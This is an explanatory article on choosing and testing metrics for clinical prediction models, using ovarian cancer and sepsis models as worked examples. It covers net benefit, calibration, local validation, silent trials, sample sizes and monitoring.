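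Experts often recommend a 10% risk threshold for this decision, but clinicians from different countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, surgeons accept 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer they treat properly, compared with only 1.5 at 40%. Clinicians chose these thresholds, although the women bear the consequences of both errors. A woman who hopes to have children may weigh these errors differently from her surgeon, so a hospital should ask patients too.

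### How net benefit works

Net benefit uses the threshold to calculate a score for the whole group. If the extensive operation has benefit B for a woman with cancer and harm H for a woman without cancer, its expected gain for a woman whose risk is p is p × B − (1 − p) × H. At the threshold t, this gain is zero, so t × B = (1 − t) × H, and H/B = t/(1 − t).

Now suppose surgeons follow the model for n women. It correctly sends TP of them (the true positives) for the extensive operation and wrongly sends FP (the false positives). The total gain is TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by n and by B gives

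net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy, credits the underlying formula to Peirce and points out that nobody can measure B and H in most applications. The formula needs only their ratio, which the threshold supplies.

At a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9. The table compares ADNEX with the two strategies that need no model.

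| Strategy | Women with cancer who get the extensive operation | Women without cancer who get it | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative operation for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensive operation for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Follow ADNEX at 10% | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |

The model's advantage over extensive surgery for everyone is 0.0144, or about 14 per 1,000 women. Following the model is worth as much as treating 14 more cancers properly per 1,000 women with no additional unnecessary operations, but this does not mean that 14 more women survive.

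Compared with extensive surgery for everyone, ADNEX spares 331 of every 1,000 women an unnecessary extensive operation, but 22 women with cancer get the conservative one. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the spared operations are equivalent to 36.8 properly treated cancers. Subtracting the 22.4 missed cancers leaves a net benefit of 14.4, which is smaller than either change. Because ADNEX spares about 15 women an unnecessary operation for every cancer it misses, anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than that should prefer extensive surgery for everyone or a lower ADNEX threshold.

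The 95% confidence interval for the model's net benefit, 0.411 to 0.475, is much wider than this advantage. But most of that uncertainty is about how common cancer is among such women, which affects both strategies, so the interval is a poor guide to the difference between them.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, showing whether a model beats both treating everyone and treating no one over the whole range of thresholds that people consider reasonable. ADNEX did so from 5% to 40%. But in *Machine learning prediction of PICC-associated thrombotic complications in critically ill patients*, a study of blood clots linked to a type of intravenous line, one of the five models had a negative net benefit at thresholds above about 18%. At those thresholds, doctors would do better to treat no one than to follow the model.

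Researchers sometimes use the curve to choose a threshold, though they should choose the threshold first. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* defined the best threshold as the one with the highest net benefit. But net benefit tends to fall as the threshold rises, whatever the model, because false positives count for more. Giving everyone the extensive operation, for example, has a net benefit of 0.458 at a threshold of 5%, 0.428 at 10% and 0.142 at 40%. Choosing the highest point therefore favours the lowest threshold on the graph, regardless of what patients or doctors think about the errors.

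Decision curves are still uncommon in some fields. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, calls them the exception there and concludes that, for most published models, there is no evidence that they would improve decisions.

### Measures that reward wrong probabilities

Van Calster and colleagues say that any measure should be proper, meaning that no model can score better on average than one that gives the correct probabilities. They say it should also have a clear focus: it should either describe only statistical performance or assess the quality of decisions, weighting errors by their consequences.

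Many familiar measures are not proper. The researchers showed this by simulating patients with known true risks, about 30% of whom had the condition. They distorted the risks and scored each version at a threshold of 10%. In the table, the "split at 30%" version divides every risk below about 30% by ten and pushes every higher risk close to 100%. The "split at 50%" version does the same on either side of 50%.

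| | Correct risks | Split at 30% | Split at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.8% | 67.8% | 73.7% |
| F1 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.437 |
| AUROC | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.270 | 0.232 |
| Net benefit | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.096 |

The version with the highest accuracy is the worst for patients. It estimates a 4.5% risk for someone whose risk is 45%, so the doctor doesn't treat him. Its net benefit is less than half the roughly 0.227 she would get by treating everyone. This version scores well on accuracy because each unnecessary treatment counts as a full error, although a doctor using a 10% threshold accepts up to nine of them for each patient she treats correctly.

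Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that accuracy is equivalent to net benefit at a threshold of 50%, where false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classification reported accuracy.

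F1 combines positive predictive value and sensitivity in one number, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of missed cases (false negatives). It isn't proper, since the "split at 30%" version scores higher than the correct risks. Its focus is also unclear, because it leaves out people the model correctly didn't flag, which implies that sparing them has no value, yet its weights aren't based on the consequences of any decision.

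F1 also depends on which outcome is called the "event". For ADNEX at 10%, it is 0.818 if the event is a malignant tumour and 0.763 if it is a benign one, though each woman's operation is the same either way. The published version of the guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists 17 measures that meet both requirements, 14 that meet one, and one, F1, that meets neither.

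A proper measure can still miss a serious fault. Dividing all of ADNEX's predicted risks by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. But no woman's predicted risk would then reach 10%, so the net benefit would fall from 0.443 to zero, and the women would have 123 times as many cancers as the model predicted. The AUROC is still proper because the wrong probabilities only tie with the right ones.

### Better probabilities, worse accuracy

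ADNEX was miscalibrated and predicted too few cancers. On average, women with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 20%, so a surgeon applying a 10% threshold was in effect using a threshold of about 20%.

Van Calster and colleagues corrected the risks with a standard method that shifts and stretches them all by the same rule, without changing their ranking. The table gives the results at a 10% threshold. The patient counts after correction come from the reported sensitivity and specificity.

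| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cancers for each one predicted | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Women with cancer who get the conservative operation | 20 | 7 |
| Women without cancer who get the extensive operation | 164 | 269 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Accuracy fell by ten percentage points even though the predicted risks were closer to the truth. The corrected model caught 13 more cancers but led to 105 more unnecessary extensive operations, or about eight per additional cancer. This is slightly below the nine that a 10% threshold treats as acceptable, so net benefit rose a little. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy or F1 would have kept the one with the wrong probabilities.

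The researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same women, which partly explains its near-perfect calibration. The gain in net benefit is also too small to matter. There is firmer evidence that accuracy and F1 fell sharply even though patients were no worse off by the standard the surgeons had set.

### Four reports to ask for

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study of a medical prediction model report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a decision curve (or a similar measure of clinical usefulness), and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition.

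If the AUROC is poor, developers may need to find better predictors. The calibration plot compares predicted with observed risk over the whole range. ADNEX's curve was almost entirely above the line of perfect agreement, so it underestimated risk for nearly everyone. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, add that calibration matters most near the thresholds doctors use. For example, predicting an 80% risk instead of 70% doesn't affect surgical decisions if the threshold is 10%.

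The plot of predicted risks shows a hospital how many patients are close to the threshold, where a small error would change their treatment. For ADNEX, most benign tumours had very low predicted risks, while the risks for malignant ones were more spread out.

The guidance treats positive predictive value and sensitivity as optional because neither is proper. That is a good reason not to choose a model by either alone, but ward staff still need to know how many alerts to expect and how many will be right.

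### The dispute over rare conditions

Many sources, including the survey *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025), describe the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) as preferable to the AUROC when a condition is rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make it.

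McDermott and colleagues prove that the AUROC and the AUPRC differ in which ranking mistakes they penalise most. Suppose a model ranks ten patients by risk, and the two who have the condition come second and sixth. The AUROC is 0.69. Moving either patient up one place raises it to 0.75. The AUPRC, calculated in the usual way as average precision, starts at 0.42. It rises to 0.67 if the patient in second place moves to first, but only to 0.45 if the patient in sixth place moves to fifth.

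The AUPRC therefore suits decisions in which only the top of the list matters and false positives are expensive, such as choosing a few molecules for laboratory tests. It is a poor choice for cancer screening, where the worst mistakes are cancers with low scores. The AUPRC gives those cancers less weight than high-scoring ones, while the AUROC weights them equally. Rarity alone doesn't determine which metric to use, because a rare condition can be one that doctors must not miss or one that is expensive to investigate.

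The AUPRC can also favour one group of patients over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of people had the condition, and repeatedly adjusted a model to raise one measure or the other. Raising the AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. Raising the AUPRC mostly helped the group with more cases, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it worsened the ranking in the other group. On four real datasets the results were mixed and the effect was mild, but it grew with the difference in prevalence between the groups.

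People who prefer the AUPRC are right that a model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alerts. McDermott and colleagues reply that an overly favorable number doesn't matter when the purpose is to compare models. It does matter to a hospital deciding whether to install one, but the hospital can judge the false alerts more directly from the positive predictive value at its own threshold than from the AUPRC. Another drawback of the AUPRC, according to *Resolving power* (2023), is that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small and the condition is rare.

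Cabitza and colleagues object to the AUROC for a different reason. They call it misleading because it covers every possible threshold, including ones no doctor would use, and prefer a "local" AUROC or average net benefit within a sensible range. Van Calster and colleagues advise against a similar measure, the partial AUROC, which counts only the part of the curve where sensitivity or specificity is acceptable. A rule such as "at least 90% sensitivity" can require very different thresholds depending on how common the condition is, so it doesn't reflect a fixed view of how harmful each kind of error is. Despite this disagreement, both groups want hospitals to judge usefulness at realistic thresholds.

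### Choosing a model when the threshold is uncertain

Doctors may agree on a range of thresholds but not on a single value, and one model may perform better than another at one end of the range and worse at the other. Flores and colleagues propose a way to average performance over the range. The ordinary Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It is a proper score, but it covers every threshold from 0% to 100%.

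Their bounded version first moves any prediction outside the agreed range to the nearest end of it. If the range is 1.66% to 3%, a predicted risk of 20% becomes 3%, because either prediction would lead to treatment at any threshold in the range. The score then measures only the errors that could change someone's treatment.

They tried this on models that predict breast cancer, which doctors can use to decide who should take tamoxifen to prevent it. An older standard recommends the drug above a risk of 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends it above 3%, and other sources often give 2%. One of the four models was designed to work well at 2%. It had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But within the range of thresholds doctors use, its error was about 18% lower than the others'. This is only one dataset, but it shows that a developer can discard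 the most useful model by scoring it on decisions its users don't face.

### What net benefit leaves out

The formula for net benefit counts every prediction above the threshold, even if staff can't act on all of them. The ward model described earlier sent 114 alerts per 1,000 patients, 16 of them correct. Suppose a rival model sends 50, 12 of them correct, and the hospital's threshold is 5%. If nurses can answer every alert, the first model is slightly better, with a net benefit of 10.8 per 1,000 patients against 10.0. But if they have time for only 60 visits and answer alerts as they come, they will find about 8 of the first model's 16 patients. Its net benefit falls to 5.7, while the rival's stays at 10.0. A hospital should therefore calculate net benefit for the number of visits its staff can make.

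Net benefit also adds up gains and losses over all patients, so it doesn't show who gets them. A model with a net benefit of 14 per 1,000 overall could have a net benefit of 30 per 1,000 for one half of the patients and slightly harm the other half. If the model underestimates risk in one group, people in that group will have to be sicker than others to reach the same treatment threshold. A hospital can check for this by drawing the calibration plot and the decision curve separately for each group, if each group has enough patients.

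Disagreement over values is harder to deal with. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Men may agree on the value of survival but differ on how bad life with the side effects would be. A man who dreads them gains less from treatment, even when he has cancer, than a man who doesn't mind them. But net benefit counts every true positive as one unit at every threshold, so averaging it over men with different thresholds adds up units of different value. The Brier score avoids this by fixing the harm of an untreated cancer and letting the burden of treatment vary.

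This objection applies more to averages across people than to a single decision curve. A doctor can still read the curve at the threshold that matches her patient's wishes. Two patients with the same predicted risk but different thresholds can make different decisions, which is an advantage of showing doctors a probability and not only an alert.

### Ranking people for scarce places

Some decisions have no threshold because the number of places is fixed, so giving one person a place means refusing another. The care programme in the cost study came close to this, since the hospital automatically identified the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

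If a programme has 50 places, the natural metric is the share of the 50 highest-ranked people who need a place. Researchers call this precision at K, where K is the number of places. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit and sensitivity would rank the models in the same order as precision at K, because once K is fixed, all three depend only on how many of the people chosen are in need.

The AUROC can be badly misleading here. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people need extra care and a programme has 50 places. Model A ranks 40 of the 100 in its top 50 and scatters the other 60 at random below. Model B ranks only 30 in its top 50 but puts the other 70 between 51st and 200th. Model B's AUROC is about 0.95 and model A's is about 0.69, yet using model A would give ten more of the places to people who need them. If the programme grew to 200 places, model B's top 200 would include all 100 people who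 need care, while model A's would include only about 50. Flores and colleagues therefore recommend the AUROC when the number of places is likely to vary.

A ranking doesn't show whether the last person chosen will benefit. If only 30 people could gain from a programme with 50 places, 20 places would go to people who couldn't benefit, even if the ranking were perfect. Well-calibrated risk predictions would reveal this. Precision at K can also hide unequal treatment, so a hospital should check whether the model finds the people with the greatest need within each group.

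### Outlines in images

A model that outlines a tumour on a scan classifies every pixel, and most pixels are healthy tissue or background. Van Calster and colleagues make no claims about tasks where true negatives are hard to define, such as finding lesions. For those tasks they cite *Metrics Reloaded*, the 2024 recommendations for image analysis by Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues.

Suppose a scan has a million pixels and a tumour covers 1,000 of them. A model outlines 1,000 pixels, 800 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 99.96%, but a model that outlined nothing would still score 99.9%. Cropping out some of the background would change both figures, even though the outlines stayed the same. The usual alternative is the Dice score, which has the same formula as F1. It is twice the overlap divided by the total size of the two outlines, here 1,600/2,000 or 0.8. Dice ignores true negatives,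 which makes sense here because they are background pixels, but would be a flaw if they were patients correctly spared an operation.

The Dice score suits some purposes better than others. If a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and another of 10, a model that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one scores 0.995. That may be good enough for tracking how much cancer a patient has, but a doctor who needs to know whether the cancer has spread should count how many tumours the model finds and how many it marks wrongly. In radiotherapy, an outline that strays into the spinal cord at one point may barely lower the Dice score, so planners also need to know the greatest distance between the model's outline and the correct one.

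### From decision to metrics

The table matches common decisions to metrics. It assumes that the label is already a reasonable stand-in for the goal.

| Decision | Choose by | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| Treat or not, with an agreed threshold | Net benefit, compared with treating everyone and no one | Calibration near the threshold |
| Treat or not, with a disputed threshold | Decision curve or bounded Brier score over the agreed range | Whether the best model changes within the range |
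| Whom to visit when staff are short | Net benefit for the visits staff can make | Alerts per shift and positive predictive value |
| Who gets a fixed number of places | Precision at K | Results within each group |
| Which model to develop before its use is known | AUROC | Calibration plot |
| Which few candidates to send for expensive tests | AUPRC | Whether the sample is large enough |
| Where a tumour's edge lies | Dice score and greatest distance between outlines | Small tumours missed |
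| Whether to give clinicians a model's advice | Quality of their decisions with and without it | Time per decision |

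## How can an organisation test a model and its metrics in its own setting?

After choosing its metrics, a hospital still needs results for its own patients, because a vendor's results usually come from elsewhere. Local validation means testing a model with the patients, records and working practices of the place that will use it.

### Why a result may not carry over

Many models, including Epic's sepsis model, perform differently from one hospital to the next. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Part 7) cites a review of deep learning models tested on outside data. Most performed worse on that data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

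One reason to test a model locally is that patients differ between sites. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher AUROC at the specialist centres.

Equipment and procedures also differ between hospitals. A model that looked for hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients who had fractures with similar patients who didn't, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill came from how the hospital had handled each patient, and another hospital might use its scanners differently.

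Even a simple data entry can mean different things depending on who recorded it. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% across clinicians, partly because they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

*Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* found that routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the automated sepsis alerts in one children's intensive care unit. A unit that gave fewer of these treatments would probably get fewer false alerts from the same system.

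A result can also go out of date in the hospital that produced it. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate.

### One outside test or repeated local ones

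Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) that a good result on one or a few outside datasets doesn't show that a model is safe or useful elsewhere. They would want to know how a model could predict readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much patients and care differ. They want every hospital to test a model before using it and regularly afterwards.

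Small hospitals may lack the data and staff to test a model locally. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint about moving a sepsis model between health systems, Valan, Prakash and colleagues point out that adapting a model locally takes additional expertise, staff and computing power. Weeks, Lavista Ferres and Weinstein (2024) add in *Artificial intelligence* that monitoring and redeveloping a model are long-term costs, which an organisation should count before deciding to use one.

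The case for local testing is strong, but it should not replace tests at many hospitals. Those tests show how much a model's performance varies between hospitals, which no hospital can learn from its own records. A small hospital can also use them to reject a poor model without running its own test. It can then spend its limited effort on what varies most between hospitals, such as calibration, which usually varies more than discrimination. It can also count the alerts a model would send, which takes only a few weeks and requires no outcome data.

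### Set the criteria, then run the model silently

Before looking at results, the hospital should write down the outcome, the threshold, the default it will compare the model with, and the result that would lead it to reject the model. Otherwise it can choose whichever definition of sepsis makes the model look best, as the results for Epic's second version showed.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* criticises researchers who declare a model validated because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, or because the confidence interval includes the developer's original AUROC. Smaller studies have wider intervals, so a hospital can meet the second criterion more easily by testing fewer patients. It might be more useful to require that the model has a higher net benefit than both treating everyone and treating no one, and sends no more than three alerts per nurse per shift.

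In a silent trial, the model then runs on live data while staff can't see its predictions. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this for six months in 2024 with a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the hospital stored predictions for 1,052 admissions and compared them with the actual lengths of stay, month by month.

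A silent trial can reveal problems that tests on past records miss. For example, an old record might list a blood test under the time a nurse took the sample, although the result reached the computer an hour later. A model tested on that record would see the result an hour earlier than it could on the ward. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using a silent trial to look for delays, missing data and types of patients the model can't handle.

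The hospital can then calculate the AUROC, plot calibration and work out net benefit, first for everyone and then by age, sex, ethnicity and ward type. But *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial can't directly show whether a model reduces workload, since nobody is using it.

### How many patients the test needs

A common rule is to use at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without. If 2% of a hospital's patients have the condition, finding 100 cases takes about 5,000 encounters. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 cases and ideally 200 or more. Finding 200 would take about 10,000 encounters.

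Standard formulas show how much the hospital would learn. One measure of calibration is the number of observed cases divided by the number the model expected, or O/E. If N is the number of encounters and φ is the share with the condition, the standard error of the logarithm of O/E is

√((1 − φ) / (N × φ)).

With 5,000 encounters and φ = 0.02, the standard error is √(0.98/100), or 0.099. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.194, so if the model is perfectly calibrated, the 95% confidence interval runs from about e^−0.194 to e^0.194, or 0.82 to 1.21. The table shows this interval and two others for a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 and a true sensitivity of 80%.

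| | 5,000 encounters (100 cases) | 10,000 (200 cases) | 18,839 (377 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E | 0.82 to 1.21 | 0.87 to 1.15 | 0.90 to 1.11 |
| AUROC | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Sensitivity | 72% to 88% | 74% to 86% | 76% to 84% |

With 100 cases, a perfectly calibrated model could appear to predict about 20% too many or too few cases. The last column comes from *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, which calculated how many patients a future model of deaths after ovarian cancer surgery would need for an O/E interval only 0.2 wide.

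Sensitivity is harder to estimate for subgroups. A group that makes up a tenth of the 5,000 encounters would have about 10 cases. If the model caught 8 of them, its true sensitivity in that group could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise against relying on the 100-case rule, because the number needed also depends on the model and the spread of its predictions. They illustrate the danger of small samples with 100 simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients. Among patients whose predicted risk was 90%, the estimated share who deteriorated ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests.

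In their method, the hospital states how common it expects the outcome to be, how well it expects the model to perform, how the predicted risks are distributed and how precise each estimate should be. Free software then calculates a sample size for each measure, and the hospital uses the largest. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to measures that depend on a threshold.

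A hospital doesn't know how well a model will perform before testing it, so the inputs to its sample size calculation are guesses. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) replace each guess with a range of plausible values. For net benefit, they also calculate how likely a study of a given size is to identify the best of three options (using the model, treating everyone or treating no one). In their covid-19 example, identifying the best option required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. A rough estimate of net benefit is enough to choose between the options when one is far better than the others.

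That seems the right approach for a hospital that only has to decide whether to switch on an alert. If doctors will quote the predicted risks to patients, the hospital needs the larger sample. A small hospital with 2,000 encounters a year would need two and a half years to reach 5,000 and more than nine years to reach 18,839. By then the model would probably be out of date, so pooling results with similar hospitals is more realistic.

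### Correcting the model and trying it with staff

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022), a review of 70 guidance papers, reports the view that poor discrimination is worse than poor calibration because a hospital can often correct poor calibration. The simplest correction multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same number. In 2011, EuroSCORE's average predicted death rate was 7.6% (odds of about 0.082), while the actual rate was 2.8% (odds of 0.029). Multiplying each patient's predicted odds by about 0.35 would roughly close the gap, and would lower a predicted risk of 20% to about 8%.

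The hospital could instead leave the predicted risks unchanged and move the alert threshold. The same patients would set off alerts as if it had adjusted the risks, but any doctor who read the percentage would still be misled. Either way, the hospital should check the change on patients whose records it didn't use in making the change.

The next step is a trial with staff. Ochsner Health in Louisiana tested Epic's sepsis model on its own patients for six months before a pilot. *Alert to Action* describes how Ochsner then sorted patients into four risk groups and interrupted staff only about the top two. During a trial, a hospital can see who responds to an alert, what they stop doing to respond, and whether their decisions improve.

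### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University trained the Sepsis Watch model on its own hospital's records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since 2018. Valan and colleagues tested the model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio with four emergency departments, two of which are not attached to a hospital. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025) concludes that the model's performance was strong and varied little between sites.

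That is true of the AUROC. The table shows the preprint's other results when the researchers set each department's threshold so that 20% of alerts were right.

| Emergency department | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 76% | 4.1 hours |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 71% | 3.8 hours |
| Green | 0.960 | 27% | 5.1 hours |
| Wadsworth | 0.928 | 61% | 3.6 hours |

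Green had the highest AUROC, but the model missed nearly three-quarters of the department's sepsis cases. It would have caught 60% of them if the department had accepted alerts that were right 16% of the time instead of 20%. A health system that applied the 20% requirement everywhere might have wrongly concluded that the model was useless in Green.

The preprint's figures for workload are less reliable. For Akron City, it gives 7 alerts a day in one place and 29 in another, both at thresholds where about 20% of alerts were right. If sepsis was as common at Akron City as across Summa (3.4% of encounters), catching 76% of cases would take about 21 alerts a day. The preprint also gives Duke's AUROC as 0.882 and 0.943 in one place and 0.83 in another, so it's unclear whether the model did better or worse in Ohio than at Duke.

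Binuya and colleagues say that independent researchers should ideally run such tests, but most of the researchers in Valan and colleagues' study worked at Duke, and three worked for a company, Cohere Med. The study's definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered a blood culture, so it missed patients whom nobody suspected of having an infection. The results are still a good reason to try the model at Summa, but they don't show that it would help patients there. Valan and colleagues recommend a silent trial, with front-line clinicians checking the flagged patients, before anyone settles on a threshold.

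### A children's model that fell short of its vendor's figures

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes how a children's health system adapted a vendor's model for two emergency departments. When a child's score passed the threshold, a nurse got an alert and the team met to discuss the child. The model predicted sepsis less well than the vendor had reported. This may be partly because the researchers used a stricter test, which took account of the threshold and the timing of alerts in actual use.

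Care nevertheless got faster. The average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance, and children got their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could be due to chance.

Even the apparent fall in deaths is doubtful. Staff recorded sepsis in 0.28% of visits before the model and 0.34% afterwards. If they had started to recognise milder cases, the death rate among children with sepsis would have fallen without any child doing better. Sepsis deaths per 100,000 visits barely changed, from about 17 to 16.

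Condition rates this low also make local testing slow. At 0.28%, a hospital needs about 36,000 visits to find 100 cases.

### Does the metric still follow the goal?

A hospital should test its metrics as well as its model. Suppose it wants patients to get the right care in time, so it tracks the share of alerts that nurses answer within 30 minutes. It can ask experienced clinicians to read the records of 100 patients whose alerts nurses answered on time and 100 whose alerts they answered late. Without knowing which group a patient is in, the clinicians judge whether she got the care she needed. The hospital then changes its software so that nurses can answer alerts from their desks, and repeats the review.

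| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts answered within 30 minutes | 50% | 90% |
| Good care, when answered on time | 90% | 75% |
| Good care, when answered late | 60% | 70% |
| Good care overall | 75% | 74.5% |

The metric rose by 40 percentage points, but care didn't improve. Before the change, a nurse who answered an alert on time had usually gone to see the patient, whereas afterwards she had often just pressed a button. With 100 records in each group, the gap in care was 30 points before the change, give or take about 11, and 5 points afterwards, give or take about 12. The sample is large enough to show that the metric has become a weaker guide, but not that it has become worthless.

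The first review alone would not have been enough, because fast answers went with good care only until the hospital changed how nurses answered. Silent trials call for the same caution. *AI as an intervention* suggests that they measure an early outcome correlated with the one that matters, but the correlation may weaken once staff start acting on alerts.

### Measuring the effect on patients

The study of the children's model compared outcomes before and after the model's introduction, which is the cheapest design and the easiest to misread. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that deaths fell after the introduction of another sepsis model, but suggests that the alert may have made emergency staff more aware of sepsis in general. If so, a training course might have reduced deaths as much.

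In a staggered rollout, the hospital switches the model on in a few wards at a time, ideally in random order. Suppose the death rate falls from 10% to 8% on wards that have the model and from 10% to 9% on wards still waiting for it. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full two-point fall to the model, even though the rate fell by one point on the wards without it. Staff may accept this design more readily than a trial because every ward gets the model eventually. However, nurses who move between wards take new habits with them, and because more wards have the model in later months, the analysis has to separate the model's effect from other changes over time.

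A randomised trial gives the clearest answer, but it can need more patients than one organisation has. A trial would need about 4,000 children with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 6.1% to 4.7%. The two emergency departments saw 1,855 in a little over three years, so they would need about 14 years to enrol enough. Randomising whole departments instead of individual children would usually require even more children.

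In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 trials and found that 81% had positive results. Trials with disappointing results may be less likely to be published, so a hospital shouldn't conclude that its own model has an 81% chance of working.

For most hospitals, a staggered rollout seems the best compromise. It costs little more than an ordinary one, since few hospitals can train every ward on the same day anyway.

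### Monitoring and rules for stopping

The University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, within about a month of its first covid-19 admission, after nurses reported that there were too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched. A stopping rule should therefore cover workload as well as accuracy.

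A rule based on small numbers will often stop a model that hasn't changed. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases, and a hospital with 20 cases a month will stop using it if it catches fewer than 70% in any month. By chance alone, this will happen in about 9% of months, so the hospital has about a two-in-three chance of stopping a sound model within a year. If it applied the rule to three months of cases at a time, the chance over a year would be under 10%, but a real failure could go unnoticed for longer.

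Accuracy is also hard to interpret once staff act on alerts, because preventing the outcome makes a correct warning look false. Duke's account of introducing Sepsis Watch, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, names this as an obstacle to retraining the model. A hospital should also track patients' outcomes, the number of alerts and how often staff act on them. It should name the person who can switch the model off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership of models and plans for retiring them, but little evidence of how organisations do either.

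### What guidelines, regulators and accreditors ask for

The main professional guidelines cover how researchers report their work. According to *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, researchers following TRIPOD-AI and DECIDE-AI should separate a model's development from its validation, report the results of each and describe the validation patients. DECIDE-AI is for early trials with staff. SPIRIT-AI covers the plans for randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI covers the results, including how people used the model and what happened when it made errors. A hospital can use these guidelines to judge a vendor's evidence, but a study that follows them may still find that the model doesn't work.

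Permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a product doesn't replace a local test either. *Transforming sepsis management* cites reviews in which fewer than 10% of FDA-approved AI devices had support from prospective clinical trials. The FDA's rules can also affect the local test. Part 4 of the orthopaedic guide says that before a silent study in the United States, the hospital's ethics board must decide whether the model counts as a medical device and so needs extra oversight. Guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 lets manufacturers get permission in advance for specified changes to a model if they set out how they will test those changes.

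The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The two organisations asked hospitals to assess a model's risks and biases, monitor its quality in use and report safety problems confidentially.

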